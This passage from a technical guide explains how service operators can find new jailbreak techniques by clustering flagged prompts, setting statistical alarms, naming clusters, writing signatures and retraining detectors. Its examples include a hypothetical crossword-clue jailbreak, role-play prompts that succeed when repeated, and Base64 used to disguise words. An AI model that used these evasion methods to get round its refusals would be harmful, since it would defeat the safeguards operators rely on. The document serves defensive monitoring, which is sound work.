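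Splitting and merging clusters can distort the counts. If the library merges two clusters that each receive four prompts a day, the combined cluster's daily count appears to double overnight. The operator should assign the past month's records to the revised clusters and recalculate their daily counts before looking for growth.

The operator can instead recluster everything each time and match the new clusters to the old ones. Two 30-day windows that start a day apart share most of their records, so the operator can match clusters by Jaccard overlap. Separate weeks share no records, so the operator has to compare centroids or typical prompts. Reclustering can find groups that old centroids would miss, but its results also vary between runs on unchanged data. At the level of agreement *TriTopic* reports for such runs, some clusters will seem to appear or disappear even when users have done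 nothing new.

| Matching method | What happens to a new attack | What can look like growth |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed centroids | Joins an old cluster, or waits in a pool if there is a maximum distance | New prompts that happen to lie nearest an old centroid |
| Incremental assignment | Waits in a pool until enough similar records arrive | Merged clusters |
| Reclustering | Can form its own cluster straight away | Random differences between runs |

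### Counting records and false alarms

Suppose one cluster has averaged 4 records a day and receives 12 today. If the records arrive independently and at a steady average rate, their daily number follows a *Poisson distribution*:

probability of exactly *n* records = *e*⁻⁴ × 4ⁿ / *n*!

Here *n*! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*. The probabilities for 12 or more add up to about 0.0009. For one cluster watched on one day, that would be strong evidence of a change.

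But the operator is watching 2,000 clusters. If they all average 4 records a day and nothing has changed, about 2,000 × 0.0009, or 1.8, will reach 12 records by chance on a typical day. Staff would investigate nearly two false alarms a day, or more than 600 a year.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm among the tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm across the 2,000 clusters at 5%, each cluster gets a threshold of 0.05/2,000, or 0.000025. The probability of at least 14 records is about 0.00008, and that of at least 15 is about 0.00002, so the alarm needs 15 records. A cluster that has tripled from 4 to 12 records no longer triggers the alarm.

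A less strict method controls the *false discovery rate*, the average share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the clusters from the smallest probability to the largest and compares each with a threshold that rises with rank. With a target of 10%, the smallest probability must be below 0.00005 to raise an alarm on its own, but the first twenty clusters all raise alarms if the twentieth probability is below 0.001. The cluster with 12 records would therefore raise an alarm only if at least 18 others had rises at least as unlikely. This method suits an operator who has many real changes to find and can tolerate a few wasted reviews.

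All of these figures depend on the records being independent, but records usually aren't, because someone whose jailbreak fails tends to change a few words and try again. If every account that uses the technique sends exactly three prompts, an average of four records a day comes from an average of 1.33 accounts, and only four accounts are needed to produce 12 records. The chance of at least four accounts in a day is about 4.6% rather than 0.09%, so the 2,000 clusters would produce about 93 false alarms a day. Even the strict threshold of 15 records would produce about 24 a day.

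Real counts often vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts. *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection* (Mathes, Lall and colleagues, 2017) used New York emergency department data in which visits for diarrhoea averaged 144 a day with a standard deviation of 42. A Poisson distribution with that average has a standard deviation of 12. Some of the difference came from seasons and days of the week, which also affect prompts. For example, more people may ask about crosswords on Sundays.

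The operator should therefore count distinct accounts as well as records. Twelve prompts from one account probably mean one person is experimenting, while twelve from twelve accounts suggest the technique is spreading. The first case still matters because the experimenter may be about to post the trick online. If the number of accounts rises suddenly, staff should check when the accounts were created and whether they behave alike, since one attacker may control many of them.

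### Alarms for slow rises and bursts

An alarm based only on today's count will miss a slow rise. A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) adds up small increases. Each day, it takes the previous total, adds the new count and subtracts both the usual average and an allowance. If the result is negative, it resets the total to zero. The table uses an average of 4 and an allowance of 2, so the CUSUM subtracts 6 each day.

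*Burst detection* treats the cluster as switching between a normal rate and a high one. If those rates are 4 and 12 records a day, a day with *n* records adds *n* × ln 3 − 8 to the evidence for a burst, so the total rises on days with eight or more records and falls on quieter days. The method also applies a fixed penalty for switching to the high rate, so one slightly busy day doesn't count as a burst.

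| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 4 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| CUSUM total | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Evidence for a burst | 0 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 6.5 |

No day comes close to the Bonferroni threshold of 15. CUSUM with an alarm level of 10 and burst detection with a switching cost of 5 both detect the rise on Friday. Burst detection also dates the start of the rise to Tuesday, so staff know where in the logs to look for the first uses.

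Another common alarm, called C2, goes off when the latest count is at least three standard deviations above the average of the previous seven days. A cluster that received nothing all week has a standard deviation of zero, so the method needs a minimum standard deviation. The usual minimum is 0.2, which makes a single record count as five standard deviations. Mathes and colleagues raised it to 1.0, so that three records are needed. In a search where most new clusters start from nothing, the minimum determines whether the alarm goes off at the first prompt or the third.

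### Scan statistics

A new attack may build up over one day or six, and testing each window length separately produces more false alarms. A *scan statistic* accounts for this by finding the most unusual of many time windows, then comparing it with how unusual the most unusual window would be if nothing had changed.

Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues (2005), in *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection*, developed a version of the scan statistic for New York's emergency departments. It looks for outbreaks in thousands of overlapping combinations of a circular area and a period covering the last one to seven days. An operator could apply it to prompts by replacing the areas with clusters. Searching groups of neighbouring clusters as well might catch an attack that the clustering algorithm has split.

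The method calculates the expected number of records in a cluster from the cluster's usual share of all flagged records. Suppose a service flags 100,000 records in a month, about 3,300 a day, and 120 of them are in one cluster, about 4 a day. The cluster's share is 0.12%. If the service flags 10,000 records today, the expected number for the cluster is 12. The Poisson test would have treated 12 records as an unusual rise, but that is the number expected on such a busy day.

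To test whether the most unusual window could be due to chance, the program shuffles the dates among the records, keeping the size of each cluster and the total for each day. It searches the shuffled data in the same way and records the highest score. After 999 shuffles, the real score is significant at the 5% level if it ranks among the top 50 of the 1,000 scores. The program searches the same number of clusters and windows in every shuffle, so the test already corrects for the number of comparisons.

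The shuffle test doesn't account for repeated searches, so at the 5% level, a daily search gives a false alarm about once every 20 days. Kulldorff and colleagues therefore also report how often a score as high would occur by chance, such as once every 45 days, which is easier for staff to interpret than a probability. The test also treats records as independent. If one person sends twelve versions of a prompt in an hour, shuffling scatters them over the month and makes the actual day look more unusual than it is. Limiting each account to one record a day would remove most of this effect.

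Kulldorff and colleagues tried the method on a year of visits for diarrhoea. The strongest signal by home address was 63 cases over two days, when 34.7 were expected. It came just before a sharp increase across the city. They judged that four of the five strongest signals in their tests were likely early signs of citywide outbreaks.

In a later, harder comparison, Mathes and colleagues added simulated outbreaks to two years of real data and set each method to give false alarms on 5% of days. The best, a forecasting method that gives more weight to recent days, caught 19% of the citywide outbreaks. C2 caught 13%, a scan over time 11%, and CUSUM less than 2%. Among the methods that also used location, the best caught 3%, and the space–time permutation scan caught none. Fewer than 7% of any method's alarms were correct.

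Many of the simulated outbreaks were small. Those added to the vomiting data averaged 7 extra cases a day, on top of about 287 ordinary ones. A jailbreak that goes from nothing to forty uses a day would be much easier to detect. But if each cluster raised a false alarm on 5% of days, 2,000 clusters would produce 100 false alarms a day. Operators would therefore need a much stricter setting, which would catch fewer of the small rises.

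### Checking that the cluster is new

A cluster can be real and growing because an old attack has become popular again. The operator can check for this by comparing the cluster with a library of known attacks. A program finds the most similar known example for each prompt in the cluster and averages the similarities. Comparing every prompt is safer than comparing only the centroid, since the centroid of a cluster that is half old and half new may resemble neither half.

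The operator also has to decide how low a prompt's similarity to known attacks must be for it to count as new. One way is to remove each known technique from the library in turn and score its prompts against the remaining techniques. These scores show how similar an unfamiliar attack would be to known ones, and can be compared with the scores of prompts whose technique is still in the library. If the two sets of scores overlap heavily, the measure won't be of much use. That may well happen, because an old technique can look new when someone words it differently or uses it with a new payload.

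Another measure is the share of the cluster that existing detectors miss. This share should be unusually high for unfamiliar attacks, as it would have been for the GCG and AutoDAN attacks with the detector that Piet and colleagues trained.

Harmless clusters can also have a high share of misses. A good detector should flag none of the parents' questions, so a high share matters only if there is independent evidence of harm, such as a harmful response or a hit from active monitoring. The prompts may also be near-copies, which a detector tends to catch or miss together, so forty missed copies of one template are closer to one piece of evidence than to forty.

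Prakash suggests ranking clusters by a risk score that combines existing signals such as toxicity and jailbreak flags. This brings the most obviously harmful clusters to the top, but it can push new attacks to the bottom, since the existing flags are least likely to catch them. An operator could keep two lists, one ranked by risk score and one of clusters where harmful responses are common but the usual detectors flag little.

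Finally, staff compare the cluster with the past by searching logs from an earlier period for prompts as close to the cluster as its own members are. If the crossword trick was just as common last October, it isn't new, even if nobody had noticed it. The earlier period should include the same season, because school terms and elections return every year. The operator also has to use the same embedding model for both periods, since embeddings from different models aren't comparable.

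### What researchers have tested on conversation logs

Prakash advises operators to track each cluster's size and share of traffic, and to trigger an alarm when the size crosses a threshold. Prakash doesn't test such an alarm in the guide, so it includes no estimate of how many attacks the alarm would catch or how many false alarms staff would face.

| Method | Evidence | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap under resampling | *LLmFPCA-detect* | Product reviews and Wikipedia text |
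| Stability with checks on held-out records | Wycik and colleagues | Simulated and biological data |
| Incremental assignment | Pattnayak and colleagues | Customer-support chats |
| Count alarms and scan statistics | Mathes and colleagues; Kulldorff and colleagues | Emergency department visits |
| Attacks that a detector misses | Piet and colleagues | Public jailbreaks and ChatGPT conversations, with part of the timing simulated |

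The support system is the closest to a working version of the whole process, since it follows clusters of conversations over 90 days. But attackers, unlike customers with a broken server, have a reason to disguise what they write. They may reword their prompts because the old wording stopped working, which would make their clusters harder to follow.

### Changes that pass all three tests

Clusters can be real, growing and new for reasons that have nothing to do with attacks. When New York first ran its scan statistic, some of the strongest signals came from hospitals that had sent incomplete data. Kulldorff and colleagues counted this in the method's favor, since it is supposed to find anything abnormal. But the signals didn't help officials looking for disease, who had to remove the affected hospitals or days before each search.

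Operators have their own versions of this problem.

| Change | Why the cluster passes | How staff can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The new model refuses a harmless type of question that the old one answered, so those refusals enter the pool for the first time | Send the same prompts to the old model |
| Product launch | Users ask about a feature that didn't exist before | Compare the cluster with the launch date and with unflagged questions about the feature |
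| Viral joke | Thousands of people copy the same strange prompt from social media | Read the prompts and responses, and search for the wording online |
| New flagging classifier | The classifier marks prompts that its predecessor ignored | Run both classifiers on records from before and after the change |

Suppose the library updates its model, and the new version refuses to discuss poisonous plants. Gardeners have asked about foxgloves for years, but their questions were never flagged. Now the questions are flagged, and they form a tight cluster that grows from nothing to 50 a day across 50 accounts and resembles no known attack. A comparison with last year's flagged records will also suggest that the questions are new. A random sample of all traffic would show that the gardeners haven't changed their behaviour.

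For this reason, an operator should keep such a sample from every period, along with a dated list of changes to the model, the product and the classifiers. A cluster that first appears within hours of a change may be a product of that change, but staff shouldn't dismiss it automatically, because a launch also gives attackers something new to attack and a joke can turn out to work as a jailbreak. Viral jokes are the hardest case for statistics because they spread from person to person just as shared jailbreaks do, so a reviewer has to read them to tell the difference.

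### Returning to the noise points

The first uses of a new technique are usually among the noise points. If the library discards the first prompt that uses it, a second one a week later will look just as isolated.

If people use a technique twice a week and the minimum cluster size is ten, weekly clustering will never find it. An operator who keeps the noise points and clusters them over longer windows could find it after five weeks, when it has ten examples. Pattnayak and colleagues' pool of unassigned complaints works on this principle.

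Over a longer window, more prompts will be close to each other by chance, because four weeks of noise points contain about four times as many records as one week and about sixteen times as many pairs. The number of noise points can also be very large to begin with, as it was with two of the three embeddings in the PIAtlas experiment. An operator might therefore cluster the noise points weekly, monthly and quarterly, and require more records or greater similarity over the longer periods. It would also have to count these extra searches when setting its alarm thresholds.

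Some records end up as noise only because of the settings or the random seed. A record that joins the same cluster in 80 of 100 runs probably belongs there, even if today's run left it out. The scores that Wycik and colleagues calculate for individual records could help staff find such records.

Old noise points are also useful after an attack is discovered. Once the crossword cluster appears, the library can search prompts it discarded in earlier months for similar ones. It may find that one account tried three versions in August that didn't work. Those failed attempts would show when the technique began and which parts of the prompt its inventor had to change.

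## Turning a cluster into an attack signature

Suppose the library's crossword cluster grows to 40 prompts from 35 accounts and passes the tests for being real, growing and new. Staff still have only a group of similar prompts. A reviewer has to work out what the prompts have in common, whether that causes the assistant to reveal endings, and how to recognise the next such prompt without blocking people who just like crosswords.

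### Choosing which prompts to read

Central prompts show what is typical of a cluster. In k-means, these are the prompts closest to the centroid. HDBSCAN supplies *exemplars*, which are prompts from the densest part of a cluster. Borderline prompts, such as those with low membership strength, show where the cluster ends. In the crossword cluster, the central prompts may be copies of one prompt posted online, while the borderline ones include a prompt about a butler who sets a crossword and a genuine question about a clue. The reviewer should also read a few prompts just outside the cluster, since the signature must not match them.

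An analyst who reads only the central prompts can miss that a cluster is a mixture. If a fifth of the cluster consists of something else, a random sample of five prompts will miss it 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and a random sample of 14 about 4% of the time. A sample of central prompts will probably miss it more often, because the prompts that don't belong tend to lie near the edge.

The most striking prompts are a poor choice too. In *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents*, Murray, Ni and colleagues (2025) had a model name groups of research papers. When the model was given only the titles of a group's most cited papers, more of its names were too vague, mostly because those papers weren't typical of the group. A reviewer who picks the prompts with the most shocking responses could make the same mistake.

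### Naming a cluster by its distinctive words

A name lets staff discuss a cluster and find it again. The cheapest way to draft one is *class-based TF-IDF*, the word-listing step of the BERTopic recipe. Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, defines it as a calculation that joins all the texts in a cluster into one long text and gives each word a score:

score of word *t* in cluster *c* = tf(*t*, *c*) × log(1 + *A* / tf(*t*))

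Here tf(*t*, *c*) is the number of times the word appears in the cluster, tf(*t*) is the number of times it appears across all clusters, and *A* is the average number of words per cluster. Some earlier methods chose words whose embeddings lay near the cluster's centroid. Grootendorst points out that those words can be misleading, because a cluster doesn't always form a ball around its centroid.

Suppose the library has 100 clusters with an average of 1,000 words each, and most people who copied the crossword prompt kept the novel about the colonel. With natural logarithms, some invented counts give these scores:

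| Word | Uses in the crossword cluster | Uses in all clusters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| colonel | 35 | 40 | 114 |
| clue | 30 | 40 | 98 |
| letters | 25 | 200 | 45 |
| the | 60 | 6,000 | 9 |

The formula ranks "the" last even though it is the most frequent word. But it ranks "colonel" first, and that word belongs to the payload rather than the technique. A technique can also consist entirely of ordinary words, as when a prompt says that the speaker has no rules, and none of those words will score highly.

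Joining the texts also hides how widely a word is used. Thirty-five prompts that each mention the colonel once count the same as one prompt that mentions him 35 times. An operator can avoid this by counting how many accounts used a word instead of how many times it appears.

### Naming a cluster with a language model

A language model can turn a cluster's sample prompts or distinctive words into a readable name. Murray and colleagues tested whether such names identify clusters as well as word lists do, using 50 clusters from each of four scientific fields. Annotators saw a cluster's journals and prominent papers and chose its label from four options. They were right 70% to 94% of the time with word lists, depending on the field, and 78% to 90% of the time with the model's names. The names did better than word lists in plant biology, slightly worse in artificial intelligence, and worse by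 8 and 12 percentage points in the other two fields.

The annotators were study authors, and the wrong options came from randomly chosen clusters in the same field. A security reviewer has a harder task because neighbouring clusters have the most easily confused names.

*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) gives the model descriptions of all the clusters in a category at once and asks for short names that tell neighbouring clusters apart. Human reviewers rated the names' appropriateness 4.58 out of 5 on average. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025), which had models describe groups of errors in machine-written text, reports less encouraging results. Descriptions by GPT-4o and Gemini scored 0.62 to 0.71 for agreement with reference descriptions on synthetic data, but only 0.32 to 0.42 on real data.

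Attack prompts are probably harder to name than either, because their authors write them to look like something else. A model may accurately describe the disguise. Here are three fluent names for the crossword cluster that would each mislead a reviewer:

| Name | What the reviewer is likely to do | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Help with crossword puzzles | Close the case as a false alarm | The attack continues |
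| Requests for detective-story endings | File it under a known payload | Nobody looks for a new technique |
| Role-play jailbreak | Match it to the butler signature | The old signature misses the prompts |

A keyword list such as "colonel, clue, letters" is obviously incomplete, so the reviewer has to open some prompts to make sense of it. A well-written name gives the reviewer less reason to read them. It also doesn't show that the cluster mixes different kinds of prompts, or that the model based the name on only five of the cluster's 40 prompts.

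The reviewer can test a cluster's name on prompts that the model wasn't given when it generated the name. Suppose a colleague checks the name "Help with crossword puzzles" against 20 prompts from the cluster and 20 nearby prompts from outside it, and it fits 18 of the first group and 15 of the second. That name is too broad to identify the attack. "Puzzle clue whose answer gives away an ending" might fit 18 prompts from the cluster and only one from outside it.

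Automatic checks catch some bad names. Murray and colleagues had the model rewrite any name that was too long, that two clusters shared, or that was closer in meaning to another cluster than to its own. *Balancing Complexity and Informativeness in LLM-Based Clustering* (2025) found that a name works when it is close in meaning to the cluster's members and unlike the other names. The name "Help with crossword puzzles" could pass all of these checks if the library has no other crossword cluster. The same paper warns that models give different names on different runs, so an operator should track a cluster by its records, not its name.

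### Reading the prompts in context

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakHunter*, built an early tool for this kind of review. It works at three levels:

- **Group.** The tool joins all of a user's messages in a conversation, computes an embedding and places the conversation on a two-dimensional map made with UMAP. The map also shows 666 jailbreaks that earlier researchers had collected. Keywords label the dense regions, and colours show how often an attack succeeded there. Researchers draw a box around a region to select it, so the grouping is partly by eye.
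- **Conversation.** A strip shows which messages and responses OpenAI's moderation service flagged, and how similar each message is to the closest reported jailbreak.
- **Turn.** The researcher sees the five most similar reported jailbreaks next to one message, with the shared words highlighted.

The tool counts an attack as successful if the moderation service flagged any response in the conversation, whether or not the user had tricked the model.

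In one case study, a safety researcher examined 399 flagged English conversations with GPT-4 from the public collection LMSYS-Chat-1M. In one region of the map, 25 of 28 conversations counted as successful, and many began alike. One user had set up a sexual story in the second turn, and the model's responses were flagged only from the sixth turn on, after a message that looked harmless by itself. The setup shared little wording with the 666 reported jailbreaks, so the researcher judged it a separate class. An internet search then showed that the paper introducing LMSYS-Chat-1M had already described it. The comparison had shown only that the prompt was missing from one list, and an operator whose library of attacks has gaps will make the same mistake.

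In the other case study, a jailbreak researcher selected 503 WildChat conversations in which the model first refused and later gave a flagged response. In one, the user sent a role-play prompt, got a refusal, sent the identical prompt again and got an answer. In another, short reminders to stay in character had the same result. The researcher concluded that tests of this jailbreak should include repetition. But the researcher had excluded every conversation in which the model kept refusing, so the case doesn't show how often repetition works. Models also vary their responses at random, so a second attempt may succeed even if the first had no effect on it.

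Nine researchers tried the tool, and eight agreed that it made jailbreaks easy to find. Two of the nine had helped set its design requirements. Jin and colleagues did not measure how many jailbreaks the researchers missed or whether a simple search would have found as many, and they list larger and longer evaluations as future work.

### Testing what causes the failure

A shared feature may not cause the failure. Perhaps the assistant reveals the endings because the novels are obscure and its safety training never covered them, and the crossword clue has no effect.

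The reviewer can find out by changing one part of the prompt at a time and sending each version repeatedly to the same version of the model. Piet and colleagues' active monitoring does part of this when it swaps the payload. The library also needs to try the payload without the technique. These results are invented:

| Version | Endings revealed in 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| Original crossword prompt | 12 |
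| Plain question about the same novel | 1 |
| Crossword prompt about other novels | 11 |
| Original without the number of letters | 12 |
| Original without the request to solve a clue | 1 |

The clue causes the failure, and it works for other novels. The number of letters makes no difference, so a signature shouldn't depend on it, even though "letters" was one of the cluster's distinctive words. A signature should depend on the parts an attack can't work without, because attackers can freely remove the rest.

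If the plain question had also revealed 12 endings, the library would have found a gap in the assistant's training rather than a new technique. A signature for crossword clues would then block puzzle fans but wouldn't stop people from getting the endings by asking directly.

### Writing a rule or retraining a detector

The simplest signature is a text pattern. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) uses lists of known phrases and rules that look for certain words near each other. It first *normalises* the text, for example by collapsing extra spaces and decoding Base64, which is commonly used to disguise words as strings of letters and digits. The library could look for "clue" within 20 words of "murderer". Such a rule is fast, and staff can see why it matched, but it misses a reader who writes "riddle" and "killer" instead.

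*AutoPYara* (2026), from antivirus research, turns clusters of malicious files into rules made of byte patterns. Beside each pattern, it prints the number of files that contain it and an estimate of how often harmless files would match. For one cluster of 613 files, the patterns shown each appeared in at least 612, while a rule from the older tool AutoYara matched only 515. A reviewer can attach the same count and estimate to a text rule, though prompts won't give such neat results because people can reword a prompt more freely than they can alter a working program.

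The number of false matches usually decides what a rule is good for. Suppose a rule catches 38 attacks a day on a service that receives a million ordinary prompts a day. If it also matches 0.1% of the ordinary prompts, using it to block prompts would stop 1,000 of them a day, and fewer than 4% of its matches would be attacks. It may still be useful for selecting prompts for a slower check. If it matched only one in 100,000 ordinary prompts, about 79% of its matches would be attacks.

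A rule written from 40 prompts will nearly always match those 40, so the reviewer should measure both numbers on prompts that weren't used to write it, preferably from later days and other accounts.

An operator can also give the examples to a detector. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested several ways to block a jailbreak technique after seeing only a few examples of it. It first used the examples to generate similar jailbreaks, a step called *proliferation*. It then compared text patterns, embeddings, an added instruction to the model, examples in the prompt of a guard model (which reads each prompt before the main model does), and retraining the guard model. Retraining reduced successful attacks the most, generalised best to new variants, and had the least effect on harmless requests. The small effect on harmless requests is partly by design, because the researchers adjusted the retrained guard's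 threshold to keep its refusal rate unchanged.

The test started with correctly identified jailbreaks. If the library includes genuine crossword questions, proliferation will turn a few wrong examples into many. Staff can reasonably write a narrow rule on the first day, check more members of the cluster while the rule is running, and retrain once they trust the examples.

### Labelling a whole cluster from one record

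Reading even a few prompts per cluster takes time when there are thousands of clusters. Panebianco, Bonfanti and colleagues (2025), in *LeakSealer*, reduce the work by having a person judge representatives and giving each verdict to the rest of the cluster, a method known as *label propagation*. It works as follows:

1. Join each query with its answer and compute an embedding of 1,024 numbers.
2. Shorten the embeddings to 50 numbers with PCA, then to 10 with UMAP.
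3. Cluster them with HDBSCAN, and treat every outlier (noise point) as a cluster of its own.
4. Have a person label each cluster's representative as malicious or legitimate.
5. Give that label to every record in the cluster.
6. Train a classifier on the labelled records, using the 50-number embeddings.

An operator uses the first five steps to analyse old conversations in the *static* setting, and the classifier from the last step to check new ones in the *dynamic* setting. A cluster can have several exemplars, and in the static tests a majority vote among them decided the label.

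The researchers tested both settings on ToxicChat, which has 10,166 records, and on their own collection of 1,048 conversations about documents containing invented personal data. In the second collection, the task was to detect answers that leaked this data. They compared LeakSealer with Llama Guard, a guard model, and with general-purpose models used as judges. In the table, *precision* is the share of records flagged as malicious that were malicious, *recall* is the share of malicious records that were flagged, and *F1* combines the two.

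| Data and setting | Precision | Recall | F1 | Best F1 among the alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, static | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| ToxicChat, dynamic | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Data leakage, static | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Data leakage, dynamic | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

In the dynamic setting, Panebianco and colleagues also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. On data leakage, LeakSealer scored 0.97 and Llama Guard 0.84. On ToxicChat, LeakSealer scored 0.76 in the results table but 0.72 in the text, and Llama Guard scored 0.56. On a smaller collection from OpenAI, LeakSealer's F1 was 0.74 in both settings, and the best alternative reached 0.79.

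The comparison favours LeakSealer because it received hundreds of correct labels from the collection it was then tested on, while the alternatives received at most a few examples. The researchers took the representatives' labels from the datasets instead of having a person assign them, so the simulated reviewer never made a mistake. A fairer comparison would be with a classifier trained on the same number of randomly chosen records.

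The dynamic tests also provide little evidence about new attacks, because the records were split at random, with 80% used for training and 20% for testing. In the leakage collection, the researchers had put every question to the model twice, once with an instruction to protect personal data and once without, so a random split can put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set. Surprisingly, the classifier did much better on leakage than the clusters that supplied its labels, and Panebianco and colleagues don't explain the difference.

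LeakSealer doesn't identify techniques either. A person labels each cluster only as malicious or legitimate, and the ToxicChat labels mark toxic content. Keywords in one example report, such as "murder, crime, logic, puzzle, riddle", describe what people asked about. An operator would still have to find out how those prompts got past the model.

### Why a purity of 0.97 is less than it seems

In the static test on ToxicChat, LeakSealer's clusters had a *purity* of 0.97. Purity is the share of records that belong to the most common class in their cluster:

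purity = (1/*N*) × sum, over all clusters, of the number of records in the cluster's largest class

*N* is the total number of records. About 92% of ToxicChat is safe, so putting the whole collection into one cluster would give a purity of about 0.92. Clustering reduced the share of records whose label differs from their cluster's majority label from about 8% to 3%. In the leakage collection, purity was only 0.77.

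Splitting a cluster never lowers purity. Suppose a cluster has six harmless prompts and four attacks, for a purity of 0.6. Splitting it into a group of four harmless prompts and one attack and a group of two harmless prompts and three attacks raises purity to (4 + 3)/10 = 0.7. Ten clusters of one prompt each have a purity of 1, so purity has the same weakness as NMI. Panebianco and colleagues acknowledge that purity doesn't penalise many small clusters or account for unequal classes.

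Treating outliers as clusters adds records that are pure by definition. These records seem to count towards the score, though the description of the method isn't explicit. Their effect would probably be small. In the example report, 393 of the 5,083 ToxicChat records were outliers. If a run with those proportions had an overall purity of 0.97, removing the outliers would lower it only to about 0.967.

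Outliers account for most of the labeling work. The report has 22 clusters and 393 outliers, so with one representative per cluster, a person would have to label 415 items, or about one for every 12 records. The benefit is that a person sees every outlier, including any first uses of a new attack.

At the other extreme, one cluster in the report contains 2,048 records, or 40% of the total. Its keywords include a person's name and the words "details, person, information", and the researchers describe it as a clear attempt to obtain information about individuals. But a model wrote those keywords from a single exemplar, and one record with a name in it is weak evidence about the other 2,047.

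### One wrong representative

Suppose the library has 1,000 records, and its 40 crossword attacks form their own cluster. The other clusters contain only harmless records, so purity is 1. The reviewer reads one crossword prompt, mistakes it for a genuine puzzle and labels it legitimate.

| Measure | Correct label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Purity | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 96% |
| Attacks found | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

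One mistake has hidden the whole attack, yet it barely shows in the purity or accuracy scores. A classifier trained on the library will learn from 40 examples that crossword attacks are harmless.

A reviewer who labels a whole cluster from one prompt will mislabel part of any mixed cluster, even if they judge that prompt correctly. Suppose a cluster contains 60 genuine crossword questions and 40 attacks. A randomly chosen prompt will be genuine 60% of the time, and all 40 attacks will then be labeled genuine. The other 40% of the time, the 60 genuine questions will be labeled attacks. Reading five random prompts would reveal the mixture 91% of the time. Reading more prompts helps less when the reviewer mistakes an attack for a genuine question, since someone fooled by one crossword attack will probably be fooled by its copies. Reading the assistant's responses, which reveal the endings, would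 help more.

### Private text in cluster summaries

More people see a cluster's name, summary and attached examples than see the original logs. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measures how often private text appears in them. It plants *canaries*, traceable strings such as invented email addresses and phone numbers, in many of its 3,000 synthetic conversations on 24 topics. It then clusters the conversations with k-means and searches the summaries for exact copies of the canaries.

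When the summaries quoted example conversations, only 51 of 1,835 canary instances (2.8%) leaked, but one quotation per cluster was enough to expose somebody in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained canaries.

Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and ran a program that removed strings resembling personal data. No canaries leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The test applied both measures together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The removal program also had patterns for canary-like strings, which made leaks less likely. The search for leaked canaries found only exact copies, so it would miss a summary that describes someone without naming them. Mehta did not test summaries written by a language model, which many operators would use.

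A minimum of 25 conversations per cluster would hide the clusters that matter most for attack discovery, including the library's crossword cluster in its first weeks. The minimum also doesn't count separate users, so 25 conversations from one person would meet it. An operator can apply the minimum to widely circulated reports and let a few authorised reviewers see smaller clusters. The examples in a signature need separate care because they may stay in use for years. Once the library knows that the clue is what matters, it can replace the rest of each prompt with invented text and check that the signature still matches.

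## What clustering has found in real traffic and public logs

Anthropic's Clio system, which Tamkin and colleagues described in December 2024, runs most of this process on a large commercial service. Anthropic built it partly to detect misuse that nobody had thought to look for.

### How Clio works

1. Clio extracts *facets*, which are single attributes of a conversation, such as its language, its number of turns or what the user asked for. A program counts the turns, and a Claude model summarises the request.
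2. Clio computes an embedding of one of the written facets and groups the conversations with k-means. On large samples, *k* can be many thousands.
3. A Claude model reads some of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and a description.
4. K-means and a Claude model together sort the clusters into broader groups, so that staff can start from a few dozen headings and work down to thousands of clusters.
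5. Staff browse the result as a tree or as a two-dimensional map. They can colour the map by facet, growth rate or safety-classifier score, and see how a cluster has changed over time.

Clio embeds a summary of each conversation instead of the conversation itself, so its clusters depend on the question the summary answers. Tamkin and colleagues give two example questions, one about the overall topic and one about the user's prompting style. The style question would suit an operator looking for new attack techniques, but Clio's published usage figures come from a question about the task.

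Clio's researchers tried other clustering algorithms but kept k-means. They found that conversations form a continuum more than separate groups, which may also be why HDBSCAN did so badly on the PIAtlas templates. With k-means, however, Clio has no noise points to save for later.

Extracting facets accounts for $45.00 of the estimated $48.81 cost for 100,000 conversations, so an operator that keeps the summaries can afford to recluster them many times for the stability checks. The estimate assumes an average of 100 conversations per cluster, so a cluster's title could easily leave out ten that used a new technique.

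### How well Clio recovers known topics

To test the whole system, the researchers had Claude generate 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 topics, such as financial planning. Clio summarised and clustered them without being given the topics. A Claude model then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 topics, which placed 94% of the conversations under the correct topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% for Georgian to 95.4% for English.

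Accuracy fell to 84% on 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful topics. The researchers think Claude was sometimes evasive both when it wrote these conversations, which made the test data worse, and when it processed them. Some topics also overlapped, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

Finding a new attack is harder than this test. Each topic had about a thousand conversations on average, while a new technique may have ten. The model that did the final sorting also had the list of topics, so it never had to identify a category that hadn't already been named. The topics differ in what users want, not in how they ask for it, so the 94% result doesn't show whether Clio would separate butler prompts from crossword prompts about the same novel.

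People also checked 5,904 assignments of real conversations to 183 clusters. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. The cluster titles were accurate for 99% of clusters from ordinary traffic and 96% of those from flagged traffic. The most common fault in the flagged clusters was a title that described the harm too generally, which could lead a reviewer to file a new technique under a familiar heading.

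### Why safety runs keep small clusters

When Anthropic uses Clio for general research, it discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. A Claude model then reads the remaining descriptions and removes any that contain private information. Clio also instructs the models to leave private details out of everything they write. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions.

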